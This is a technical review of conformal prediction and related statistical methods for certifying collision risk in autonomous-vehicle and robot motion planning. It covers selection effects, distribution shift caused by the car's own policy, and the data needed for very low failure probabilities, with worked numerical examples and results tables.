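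In tests on a simulated quadrotor with random disturbances and a target of 90%, all the plans that the planner returned reached the goal safely, compared with about 55% for a planner without the margin. But finding the worst of all possible plans is generally intractable, so the calibration tried only ten plans for each of its 100 problems. The measured worst case can therefore be too small, and the theorem doesn't account for that.

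Another remedy is to use the first 300 paths only to choose an action, and then test that action on fresh paths. The test needs only 299 paths at $\beta = 0.05$, however many candidates there were. If the action's true risk is 1%, it passes in just under 5% of runs, as intended. But even an action with a risk of 0.1% fails in 26% of runs, because a single hit is enough to reject it. The car then has to brake, unless $\beta$ was divided in advance among several attempts. Fresh paths from a model require only computing time, whereas unused recordings of real people soon run out.

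### JEPA-Shield

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that parks a car or a tractor with a trailer using bird's-eye images. It improves its plans step by step, and a planner of this kind may examine thousands of candidates. Its world model is a neural network that takes a series of controls and predicts a compressed representation of the images that will follow. A second network converts this representation into positions. Split conformal prediction then puts a tube around the predicted motion. The tube's width comes from the largest scaled error over the whole path in each of 1,000 recorded trajectories, for 95% coverage.

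For the car, the planner samples 192 control sequences in each of seven rounds, or 1,344 per planning cycle. A safety check called the shield keeps only the part of each sequence after which the vehicle can still stop without the tube touching an obstacle. The planner averages the remaining sequences, giving more weight to those with lower costs, and starts the next round from that average. The shield also checks the final plan.

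Kim and colleagues note that the coverage is "not simultaneous over all candidates examined by the planner", and that applying it to the final plan requires that plan to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. This assumption is doubtful because the calibration sequences came from recorded experts and controllers, while the planner searches for sequences that the world model predicts will turn out well. Some of these will look good only because the prediction is wrong. The guarantee also covers only a plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning, but the vehicle replans every 0.2 seconds.

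The test results are much better than this guarantee. The 288 parking trials had no collisions or other violations, and the vehicle parked successfully in 84.4% of the trials with a simple simulated car, 82.3% with the trailer and 99.0% with a car in a photorealistic scene. Without the shield, 34.4% of the trailer trials were unsafe. With the shield but without the tubes, some trials with both the simple car and the trailer were unsafe. If the trials are independent, 288 trials without a violation give an upper limit of 1.0% on the probability of a violation at $\beta = 0.05$. This limit includes the effects of selection because the vehicle followed the plans it had selected, but it applies only to parking tasks like these, with stationary obstacles.

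### Certifying the selected trajectory

The mismatch in JEPA-Shield disappears if the calibration cases are the planner's own choices. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) treats the forecaster, the list of candidate trajectories and the rule for choosing among them as one fixed procedure, and calibrates how far that procedure overestimates the clearance of the trajectory it selects. Clearance is the smallest distance between the car's rectangle and anyone else's over the next four seconds, and is negative if the rectangles overlap.

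The method has four steps:

1. The planner selects a trajectory, and the program calculates its predicted clearance $\hat m$.
2. The program looks up what the other road users did in the recording and calculates the actual clearance. The score is the predicted clearance minus the actual one.
3. For each drive session, the program keeps only the largest score, because decisions within one drive are not independent. It then takes the usual conformal quantile $\hat q$ of the session scores.
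4. For a new drive, the certified clearance of every selected trajectory is $\hat m - \hat q$.

If sessions are exchangeable, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, all the selected trajectories in a new session have at least their certified clearance. This holds even if the forecast is wrong, because the scores include its errors. To predict the clearance, the program uses a smooth formula instead of the exact distance between rectangles, and Chang and Ahmed prove that the formula never exceeds the exact distance.

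They compared two ways to predict the clearance. The first uses a single predicted future. The second uses many sampled futures and averages the worst of them, a quantity called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If $M$ is the clearance in a random predicted future and $F_M^{-1}$ is its quantile function, the average over the worst share $a$ is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(M) = \frac{1}{a}\int_0^a F_M^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

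If the three smallest clearances among ten sampled futures are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 m, the CVaR for $a = 30\%$ is 0.5 m.

The test used 300 recorded drives from the driving benchmark nuPlan, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Half of the drives were for calibration and half for testing, with one decision per drive. An existing planner, PDM-Closed, supplied 15 candidate trajectories for each decision. The program certified a trajectory if its certified clearance was zero or more.

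| Predicted clearance | Target $1-\delta$ | Correction $\hat q$ | Actual clearance at least as certified | Trajectories certified | Certified but overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single future | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Single future | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% | 0.7% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% | 1.3% |

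Averaging the worst 30% gave almost the same results. With CVaR the correction is much smaller, because the pessimistic prediction rarely overestimates the clearance. More usefully, CVaR certified about 131 of the 150 test trajectories at the 90% target, compared with about 103 using the single future. Three of the 131 and one of the 103 overlapped with a recorded road user. These overlaps are too few to show whether CVaR certificates are less reliable.

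The guarantee limits the probability that a trajectory is both certified and overlapping, but the share of certified trajectories that overlap can exceed that limit. With a single future and a 95% target, the program certified 40.7% of trajectories. If 5% of all trajectories were both certified and overlapping, the most the target permits, about 12% of the certified trajectories would overlap.

The certificate also holds for only one selection rule. A rule based on predicted clearance and PDM-Closed's own rule chose different candidates in about 90% of the 300 cases, so an engineer who changes the rule has to calibrate again. Using the largest overestimate among all 15 candidates as the score avoids this, because it certifies every candidate at once. Chang and Ahmed describe this variant but don't report how much larger the correction becomes.

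Using one decision per drive probably makes the corrections look smaller than they would be in service. A car that plans ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, and the score for that hour would be the worst overestimate among them. Chang and Ahmed also simulated a simpler version in which the car repeatedly replanned, but it used no calibrated correction and they claim no guarantee for it. Extending the guarantee to continuous driving would require calibrating on complete drives under the fixed planner. Recorded traffic isn't enough, because the other road users reacted to the car that made the recording, not to the trajectory the planner later selected.

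## When people behave differently from the calibration data

A calibrated region can fail a particular group of people even when nothing has changed since the recordings. Suppose a region contains 99% of the pedestrians who walk straight on and 60% of those who turn. If a share $q$ of pedestrians turn, the average coverage is

$$0.99(1-q) + 0.60\,q,$$

which equals 95% when $q = 0.04/0.39$, or about 10%. Of 1,000 pedestrians, roughly 103 turn and 41 of those leave the region, along with 9 of the 897 who walk straight. The 95% is correct, but four fifths of the misses come from a tenth of the people.

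### Why no method covers every situation

A planner would prefer a guarantee for the pedestrian in front of the car. Let $X$ be everything the car has observed about a person, $Y$ the person's future position and $C(X)$ the region. Coverage in every situation means

$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

for almost every $x$, whatever the distribution of people's behaviour. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can achieve this. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the result: any method with this property returns regions of infinite expected size at almost every $x$ that has no probability of its own. Exact positions, speeds and gaze directions are inputs of that kind, because they never recur exactly.

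To see why, suppose we have 199 recordings and a new pedestrian in situation $x$. Now suppose a second world differs from ours only in a tiny range of situations around $x$, where everyone ends up at the same spot $y$. If the range is small enough, the 199 recordings almost certainly include nobody from it, so the method returns the same region in both worlds. For 95% coverage in the second world, that region must contain $y$ for at least 95% of the possible sets of recordings. Since $y$ could be anywhere a person could reach, the region's expected area must be at least 95% of the total area a person could reach. On an unlimited plane, the expected area is therefore infinite. If nobody can get further than 9 m in 3 seconds, it is at least 242 m², compared with 6 m² for a circle with a radius of 1.4 m.

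The result doesn't apply to a finite list of situations that recur, such as a red or a green pedestrian signal. If engineers assume that similar situations lead to similar behaviour, they can achieve coverage in each situation as the number of recordings grows without limit, but not with any fixed number. Predicting only the mean or median outcome in a given situation, instead of a full region, doesn't help much. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for those targets.

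### Coverage by group

A weaker aim is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all pedestrians, however anyone defines the group. Average coverage of 99.5% is enough to guarantee this, because even if the 0.5% of pedestrians who leave their regions all belong to one such group, they make up at most 5% of it. Raising average coverage from 95% to 99.5% requires at least 199 recordings instead of 19, and for Gaussian errors it increases the area of the circle by 77%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this crude one.

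Guarantees for separate groups are easier to provide if engineers choose the groups in advance. They can calibrate separately for people who face the road and people who don't, which gives each group its own 95% guarantee. If one pedestrian in five faces the road, about 1,000 recordings provide 199 for that group. If groups overlap, each person gets the largest radius of any group they belong to. Barber and colleagues also analyse groups of people similar to a given individual, and show that the guarantees become harder to provide as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

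The car must be able to identify a person's group when it makes the forecast. "People who turn" doesn't qualify, because nobody knows who will turn until they do. Gaze direction may identify some of them, but the guarantee for people who face the road still averages over those who turn and those who don't.

Another option is to let the region's size depend on the input. Lindemann and colleagues describe a method that divides each error by a neural network's estimate of the typical error for that input, so that people who are hard to predict get larger regions. This may bring the 60% closer to the 99%, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

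### The car changes the behaviour it forecasts

Suppose the recordings come from cars that keep their speed, and 5% of the people waiting at the kerb step out in front of them. The pavement is then a region with 95% coverage. A manufacturer now introduces a new driving policy (the rule by which the car chooses its actions), under which the car slows down when someone is waiting and speeds up again if its path stays clear of the region. Many people take the slowing as an invitation to cross, and 40% step out. The pavement's coverage is now only 60%, but the car will still speed up because its path is clear of the pavement.

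More recordings under the old policy would only measure the 5% more precisely. Recording people under the new policy would give a region that includes the road, but a car that uses that region stops for everyone, which changes people's behaviour again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. They write the pedestrian's next state as

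$$y_{t+1} = f_Y(y_t, x_t, u_t, \nu_t),$$

where $x_t$ and $u_t$ are the car's state and control input, and $\nu_t$ stands for the person's own intentions. A new policy changes $u_t$, and therefore the distribution of $y$. The calibration cases and the new case are then no longer exchangeable. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use the term "endogenous distribution shift" for a change of this kind, which the car itself causes. It's a separate problem from choosing the best-looking of many plans, since it would arise even if the policy only ever considered one.

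### What a shift does to coverage

With independent recordings and no shift, coverage varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, work out how this distribution changes when those assumptions fail. If only the new cases differ, the radius still comes from the old error distribution, but its coverage has to be evaluated under the new one. In their example, Gaussian errors become 10% larger, which lowers 90% coverage by about three percentage points.

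The effect on the share of calibration sets with low coverage is greater. With 199 recordings and a 95% target, making these one-dimensional errors 10% larger raises the share of sets with coverage below 92% from 3.9% to about 36%. More recordings would make coverage less variable, but it would settle near 92.5% instead of 95%.

Dependence between the recordings instead affects how much coverage varies. Ramos and colleagues show that when calibration data come in clusters of nearly identical scores, such as many clips from one video, the number of clusters determines this variation. For example, 1,990 clips of 199 pedestrians, with ten nearly identical clips of each person, give the same beta law as 199 clips. The overlapping walks that De Groot and colleagues' robot stored have a similar effect.

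### Reweighting the old recordings

Some shifts change how often each situation occurs but not how people behave in it. Near a school, for instance, three times as many of the pedestrians may be children as in the calibration data. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each recording by the ratio of its situation's probability in the new setting to its probability in the old one. Lindemann and colleagues note that the guarantee requires these ratios to be known.

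The same idea can handle a new driving policy if the car's action counts as part of the situation. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that reweights recorded trajectories in this way and keeps the guarantee of average coverage. Suppose the old drivers slowed down for 2% of waiting pedestrians and the new policy does so for 40%. Each recording with a slowing car gets a weight of 20, and the others get 0.61. Among 199 recordings, only about four have the large weight, and the effective sample size, by the usual measure, is about 24 equally weighted recordings.

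The weights are also wrong if the old drivers slowed down for a reason that the recording doesn't show. For example, if they slowed down mainly for people who were already leaning forward, those four cases exaggerate how often slowing brings people into the road. If the old drivers never slowed down, we can't learn how people respond to slowing by reweighting the data.

### Regions enlarged for an assumed shift

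Robust conformal prediction makes the region large enough for every shift up to a chosen size. A common measure of size is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for densities $p$ (old) and $q$ (new) is $\int q\ln(q/p)$. It is zero if the two are equal. Suppose the new score distribution is within a divergence of $\epsilon$ from the old one, and that the region's miss rate was $m$. The divergence between any two distributions is at least the divergence between the probabilities that they give to a single event, so the new miss rate $m'$ must satisfy

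$$m'\ln\frac{m'}{m} + (1-m')\ln\frac{1-m'}{1-m} \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

With $m = 5\%$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the largest possible $m'$ is about 13%. To keep the miss rate at or below 5% after any such shift, the engineer has to calibrate for a miss rate of 0.8%, which takes at least 123 recordings instead of 19. For $\epsilon = 0.2$, she needs about 2,900 recordings. If she has fewer than the required number, the only region with a guarantee is the whole plane.

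The considerate car causes a much larger shift. When the share of people who step out rises from 5% to 40%, the divergence is at least 0.56, and a finite region with a 5% miss rate would require about 3.6 million recordings. Total variation distance is simpler, because a shift of size $\epsilon$ adds at most $\epsilon$ to the miss rate. But this shift is at least 0.35, so no amount of data would give a finite region that keeps the miss rate below 5% for every shift of that size. Robust regions therefore suit small changes, such as a slightly different camera or town, better than a change in what people decide to do.

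The formula requires a value for $\epsilon$, and recordings alone aren't enough to determine a safe one. Hore and Barber's impossibility result for total variation distance also rules out a finite upper bound on the KL divergence, because a finite KL divergence implies a total variation distance below 1.

The engineer can check the miss rate directly. If 59 pedestrians in a row stay inside the region under the new policy, she can conclude at $\beta = 5\%$ that the miss rate is below 5%, without knowing $\epsilon$. However, the car has to drive past those 59 people before anyone knows the region is valid. A safety driver who intervenes when someone moves would also change the policy under test.

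*When Environments Shift* (2026) reduces the shift before correcting for it. It uses a diffusion model to represent the changed environment, then uses robust regions to account for the discrepancy between this model and the actual environment. If the model is good, the remaining discrepancy may be small, but someone still has to quantify it.

### A planner that estimates the shift while driving

A constant $\epsilon$ large enough for the worst moment makes a car too cautious the rest of the time. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a thesis at TU Delft, describes a planner that adjusts it during the drive. The planner repeats four steps:

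1. It compares another vehicle's recent movement with earlier forecasts. If the error is within a calibrated threshold, it uses the ordinary region.
2. If the error is larger, it assumes that the vehicle is reacting to the car. It takes samples of the calibration errors $R$ and enlarges them to
$$R_e = \frac{R}{1-0.2\,e^{-d^2/(2\cdot 8^2)}},$$
where $d$ is the distance between the two vehicles in metres.
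3. It estimates the KL divergence between the enlarged and the original errors.
4. It calculates a robust region for that divergence and plans around it.

The estimate in step 3 is calculated from the distance and two constants that Prashar chose, not from measurements of how the other vehicle reacts. Under this formula, errors are 14% larger at 8 m and at most 25% larger at any distance. If the formula were exactly right, multiplying the ordinary radius by the same factor would be enough, and no divergence would be needed. The robust region also covers other shifts of the same size, but it is still an assumption that real reactions are that small.

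Prashar tested the planner in a traffic simulator, starting from 100 recorded scenes, with a target coverage of 80%. The simulated vehicles drove up to 20% faster or slower than their own plans, and new vehicles appeared near the car every four seconds.

| Planner | Coverage | Average region size | Time in collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for shift | 70% | 0.50 m | 22% |
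| Estimated shift | 77% | 0.52 m | 16% |
| Constant worst-case shift | 93% | 0.73 m | 24% |

Estimating the shift recovered most of the lost coverage. The worst-case planner had by far the best coverage, but it also failed most often, because its large regions left too little room between neighbouring vehicles and it often drove off the road. The planner with the estimated shift also had to relax its collision constraint 20% of the time, and a guarantee about the regions doesn't help when the plan enters them. The changes in speed came from the experiment's settings, not from the car's behaviour, so the test shows more about how well the planners handle unusual driving than about how well they handle reactions to the car.

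### Recalibrating after each change of policy

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid large shifts by changing the policy in small steps. They begin with a radius, say 2 m, that is known to be safe for the initial policy. The car then drives repeatedly under that policy, and the program calibrates a new radius from the observed paths, with a two-layer guarantee. If the pedestrians stayed within 1.4 m of the forecast, the car can pass closer. But passing closer changes the policy, so the program adds a margin for the pedestrians' response before using the new radius.

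The margin comes from a sensitivity constant $S$. If no control input changes by more than $\Delta$ at any time step, no pedestrian's path moves by more than $S\Delta$. With $S = 0.5$ m per m/s² and a change in braking of at most 0.4 m/s², the radius grows from 1.4 m to $1.4 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.6$ m. The car then drives under the new policy, and the process repeats. Unlike its predecessors, the method gives a separate guarantee for each update, but the chances of a false bound add up over the updates.

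The program calculates $S$ from limits on how fast $f_Y$ can change, which must be known. Like the step-by-step bounds on forecasts, $S$ can grow quickly with the horizon. Suppose a change of 1 m/s² in braking can move a person by 1 cm in each step, and each step can multiply earlier differences by 1.22. After twelve steps the bound is 45 cm, without counting the effect of the car's changed position.

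This assumption poorly describes a decision to cross. If someone steps out only when the car brakes harder than 2 m/s², increasing the braking from 1.99 to 2.01 m/s² can move that person 4 m into the road within 3 seconds. $S$ would have to be enormous to allow for this, even though few people may have a threshold in that narrow range. A limit on the share of people who change their minds would describe this behavior better than a limit on how far everyone moves. Recordings under the old policy alone can't establish either limit. The method also plans each run in advance and doesn't adjust to the pedestrian during the run.

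Binny and Dixit also alternate between calibrating and changing the controller, and give conditions under which the process converges. Convergence alone doesn't protect people during the process. Suppose that when a car uses a radius of $r$ metres, pedestrians react so that 95% coverage requires a radius of $1 + 0.3r$ metres. Starting at 1 m, successive calibrations give 1.3 m, 1.39 m and 1.417 m, approaching a limit of about 1.43 m. Every radius before the limit is too small for the behaviour it produces. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.3, the radius would grow without limit.

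### Adjusting the region after every miss

Adaptive conformal prediction doesn't assume any limit on the shift. It changes the region as outcomes arrive. In the version that Lindemann and colleagues present, the program uses a working failure level $\delta_t$ for case $t$ and updates it by

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 5\%$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the working level by 0.95 percentage points, which enlarges the region, and each success raises it by 0.05. If the level reaches zero, the region becomes the whole plane.

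Adding up $T$ updates shows what this achieves:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \delta + \frac{\delta_1 - \delta_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The working level cannot fall below $-\gamma$, because no miss is possible once the region is the whole plane. If the level starts at 5%, there can therefore be at most six more misses than 5% of the cases, however people behave, so the miss rate over 1,000 cases is at most 5.6%. This bound is not probabilistic, and it doesn't require anyone to verify how much behavior has shifted.

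The long-run guarantee applies only to the overall miss rate. All the misses may involve people who stepped into the road, while the forecasts for people who stayed on the pavement all succeed. After a sudden change in behaviour, the predicted region may miss six people in a row. A program that ignores the forecast and repeatedly returns the whole plane 19 times, then an empty region once, also has a long-run miss rate of 5%. The car can check a three-second forecast only after three seconds, when it is too late to correct that forecast.

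Huang, He and Miao apply this type of control to vehicle forecasts in *CUQDS*. A Gaussian process estimates the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each forecast, and the program adjusts the multiplier $q_t$ in the interval $f \pm q_t\sigma$ after every prediction. On the driving dataset Argoverse 1, the full method improved the accuracy of existing forecasters by 7% on average and reduced their estimated uncertainty by 25%. Neither figure measures coverage, and lower uncertainty helps only if the intervals still contain the true paths often enough. *CUQDS* guarantees coverage only in the long run, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction* notes the same limit for AdaptNC, which adapts the error score as well as the threshold.

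### Losing confidence in the model of one person

An older approach checks whether the model is failing for a particular person. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) models someone who walks towards a known goal. The probability of an action $u$ is proportional to $e^{cQ(u)}$, where $Q(u)$ is higher for more direct routes and $c$ is the model confidence. The forecast is a narrow band towards the goal when $c$ is large, and every direction is equally likely when $c$ is zero. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $c$ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as the person moves.

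Suppose $c$ is equally likely to be 5 or 0.1, and the person can choose between two actions, "direct" and "detour", with $Q$ higher by 1 for "direct". The forecast gives a detour a probability of 24%. If the person takes a detour, the low value of $c$ becomes 99% likely, and the forecast for another detour rises to 47%. But if the person first takes ten direct steps, a single detour raises the forecast only to 6%, because the direct steps are strong evidence for the high value of $c$. Fisac and colleagues therefore give older observations less weight.

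Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small quadcopter flying around a walking person, and required a collision probability of at most 1%. When the person walked around a spill on the floor that the robot's model didn't include, the forecast widened. The method uses no calibration set, so the 1% is a probability under the model, and they state that any such guarantee depends on its model. They also assume that the person doesn't react to the robot. If someone walks as predicted until they step in front of the robot, the method won't widen the forecast in time.

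## How much data a very small collision risk requires

Fisac and colleagues allowed their quadcopter a collision probability of 1%, and De Groot and colleagues allowed their robot 25%. Cars need a far lower probability because they drive for so many hours. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, surveyed methods for planning safely around people and found none that used a failure probability δ below 0.001. If a car is safe with probability $1-\delta$ in every ten-second window, δ = 0.001 allows up to one failure per 1,000 windows on average, or one in about 3 hours. Cheng and colleagues argue for a δ of $10^{-8}$ or less, which allows at most one failure in about 280,000 hours on average, or 32 years of non-stop driving.

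Crash statistics suggest that this target is reasonable. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where the driverless-taxi company Waymo compares its cars with them, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At 50 km/h a car covers 139 m in ten seconds, so this rate is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per ten-second window. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had 55 fewer serious or fatal crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. This implies that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over those 271 million miles, or $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per window. A car with δ = $10^{-8}$ would therefore fail about half as often as human drivers have serious or fatal crashes.

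The forecast may not have to reach $10^{-8}$ by itself. If it fails in one window in 10,000, a separate emergency brake fails one time in 10,000, and the failures are independent, the combined rate is $10^{-8}$. Cheng and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. For example, if someone steps out too late for the forecast to anticipate it, the brake also has very little time to work.

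### The motorway experiment of 2021

Cheng and colleagues tested several ways of representing uncertainty on highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. They cut the recordings into ten-second trajectories and had the models predict the last eight seconds of each from the first two.

The researchers made the task easier than real driving in two ways. They trained the models only on trajectories that closely matched the test cases, with similar surrounding traffic and positions within 2 feet (0.6 m) during the first two seconds. The models faced no unfamiliar situations, so there was no generalisation gap. An oracle also gave the models each car's target lane. They counted a violation only if the car left its predicted region within a two-second replanning horizon.

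The best-fitting Gaussian gave roughly the right number of violations for δ of 0.01 and above, but was highly inaccurate below that. Mixtures of two, three or four Gaussians were no better at low δ. More data can't correct a model that assumes the wrong shape of distribution. In one test, the researchers fitted a Gaussian to artificial data from a Gaussian distribution with symmetric but non-uniform noise added. New points from the same source violated the fitted model's low-δ bounds about ten times as often as expected.

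Cheng and colleagues also tried quantile bounds, which assume no particular shape. For each δ, the program looks for the smallest convex tube that contains a share $1-\delta$ of the training trajectories. These bounds also became unreliable as δ fell, because few trajectories lay outside them. However, doubling the data halved the smallest δ at which they were still accurate. They extended this trend to $10^{-8}$ and estimated that it would require trillions of kilometres of driving. All cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion km in 2018.

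### Does it really take trillions of kilometres?

The straight line is plausible because, out of $N$ recordings, about $N\delta$ lie outside a bound at level $\delta$, and an accurate estimate requires at least a few such recordings. If ten are enough, $N$ must be about $10/\delta$, so a $\delta$ ten times smaller requires ten times as many recordings.

The number of recordings needed at each risk level depends on the method. Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a million artificial training points in two dimensions, and the quantile bounds were accurate only down to about δ = 0.001, where 1,000 training points lie outside the region. If an engineer instead fixes the region's shape in advance and calibrates only its size, the same data reach δ = $10^{-5}$, a hundred times lower, where ten points lie outside and determine the miss rate to within about a third. The smallest convex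 set probably does worse because its shape can adapt to chance features of the training data. A different method could therefore change the estimate in the trillions considerably, although the required data would still grow as $1/\delta$.

Cheng and colleagues argue that no method can scale better, and cite a lower bound from learning theory. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, states it with separate symbols for the error rate and the probability that learning fails. If δ is the error rate and β the probability of failure, some distribution requires at least

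$$N \ge \max\left\{\frac{d-1}{32\,\delta},\ \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\ln\frac{1}{\beta}\right\}$$

examples, for δ up to 1/8 and β up to 1/100. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available regions can divide into "inside" and "outside" in every possible way. Circles around a fixed centre have $d = 1$. At δ = $10^{-8}$, the first term reaches a trillion kilometres of ten-second windows at 50 km/h only if $d$ is about 2.3 million.

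Cheng and colleagues use one symbol for both δ and β, which gives their formula a term that grows as $\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$. If β stays fixed, both terms grow as $1/\delta$, so the line in their data would be straight for any $d$, though they take its straightness as a sign that the term with $d$ dominates. The theorem also describes the worst case over all distributions, for a task in which every training example has a correct label. A recorded path has no such label, because people in the same situation do different things. The theorem makes the $1/\delta$ growth more credible, but it doesn't prove that forecasting motorway traffic requires trillions of kilometres of data.

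### Testing one fixed bound

Checking a bound takes much less data than learning one. If engineers fix the rule that produces the regions and then find no violation in about $3/\delta$ new, independent windows, the zero-hit formula gives 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 10^{-8}$, that is $3 \times 10^8$ windows, or about 42 million km of driving at 50 km/h.

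A trillion kilometres is 24,000 times as far. It would provide enough data for a separate test in each of 24,000 equally common situations, which is closer to what a planner needs. A single test limits only the average failure rate, and an average of $10^{-8}$ still allows a rate of $10^{-4}$ in a situation that makes up one window in 10,000.

A region can also pass the test by being very large. If we assume that no pedestrian moves faster than 10 m/s, the region after 3 seconds is a circle with a radius of 30 m. Pedestrians would probably stay inside it across hundreds of millions of windows, but a car that had to avoid it would stop for everyone near the road. Cheng and colleagues' Gaussian model has the same problem on the motorway. Because drivers occasionally swerve, its tube for δ of about $10^{-7}$ extends into the neighbouring lanes, so other cars would have difficulty driving alongside.

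Real windows are not independent either, because consecutive windows often contain the same drowsy driver or the same icy road. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026), which develops a controller that plans repeatedly over a short horizon, notes that the controlled system itself makes rare excursions cluster in time. It measures the clustering with the extremal index, a number between 0 and 1 whose reciprocal is the average cluster size. If violations come in clusters of five, $3 \times 10^8$ clean windows show only that the violation rate is below $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Showing that it is below $10^{-8}$ would take 208 million km. The original 42 million km would still be enough to bound how often clusters begin, which may matter more, since a car rarely keeps driving after a collision.

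### Importance sampling

Simulators can produce rare events without endangering anyone, but ordinary sampling is slow. Cheng and colleagues calculate that drawing $10^8$ paths from Social-GAN, a generative forecaster for pedestrians, would take more than 5 million seconds, or 58 days. Estimating a probability $p$ with a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(p\varepsilon^2)$ samples (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*). For $p = 10^{-8}$ and an error of 10%, that is about ten billion samples.

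Importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than the model would, reduces this number. If the model's density is $p_0$ and the program draws from another density $p_\theta$, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_0(X_i)}{p_\theta(X_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{X_i \text{ is a collision}\}.$$

Weighting each sample by the ratio corrects for drawing dangerous paths more often than the model would. Suppose the model gives a pedestrian a probability of $10^{-6}$ of dashing into the road, 1% of dashes hit the car, and no other path hits it. The program draws 10,000 dashes, each with a weight of $10^{-6}$, and sees about 100 hits. The estimated collision probability is about $10^{-8}$, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Sampling directly from the model would take ten billion samples to reach the same accuracy.

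Nobody knows the best $p_\theta$ in advance, so O'Kelly and colleagues simulate a batch of drives, pick the most dangerous ones, shift the sampling distribution towards them and repeat. In their motorway simulator, which included a complete driving system, this produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary sampling. More recently, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported that learned samplers found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary simulation found none.

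*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that importance sampling can fail when the sampling distribution doesn't cover the target. For example, if some pedestrians are hit after tripping at the kerb, but the program samples only pedestrians who dash into the road, the estimate leaves out the tripping collisions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a two-layer guarantee for a finite number of samples. Such a guarantee covers the sampling error in estimating the model's failure probability.

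It can't correct the model. If real people dash into the road with a probability of $10^{-4}$, the risk in the example is $10^{-6}$, but the program will return $10^{-8}$ however long it runs, because the frequency of dashes is one of its inputs. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probability is meaningful only if the distribution of normal traffic can be estimated. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises failure rates published without evidence that they reflect real outcomes. A model can at least help to identify the inputs that need measuring. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) proposes one for this purpose but notes that some of its parameters may remain hard to estimate because they concern very rare events.

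### Extrapolating from smaller errors

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of rare events from the sizes of less rare ones. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, use it to extend conformal prediction to levels where the usual method would return an infinite region. Above a high threshold $u$, the distribution of many kinds of error approaches a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. If a share $p_u$ of errors exceeds $u$, the radius for a failure probability δ is

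$$q_\delta = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\delta}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right].$$

For ξ = 0 this becomes $u + \sigma\ln(p_u/\delta)$. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which very large errors remain fairly likely, and a negative ξ means that errors have a maximum.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 recorded pedestrians have forecast errors above 1.4 m, and σ is 0.3 m. An estimate of ξ from these 500 errors has a standard error of about 0.045. If the estimate is zero, values between −0.09 and 0.09 are plausible.

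| δ | Radius if ξ = −0.09 | Radius if ξ = 0 | Radius if ξ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 2.4 m | 2.6 m | 2.8 m |
| $10^{-5}$ | 3.2 m | 4.0 m | 5.2 m |
| $10^{-8}$ | 3.9 m | 6.0 m | 11.4 m |

At $10^{-3}$ the uncertainty hardly matters. At $10^{-8}$ it decides whether the region covers one lane or three.

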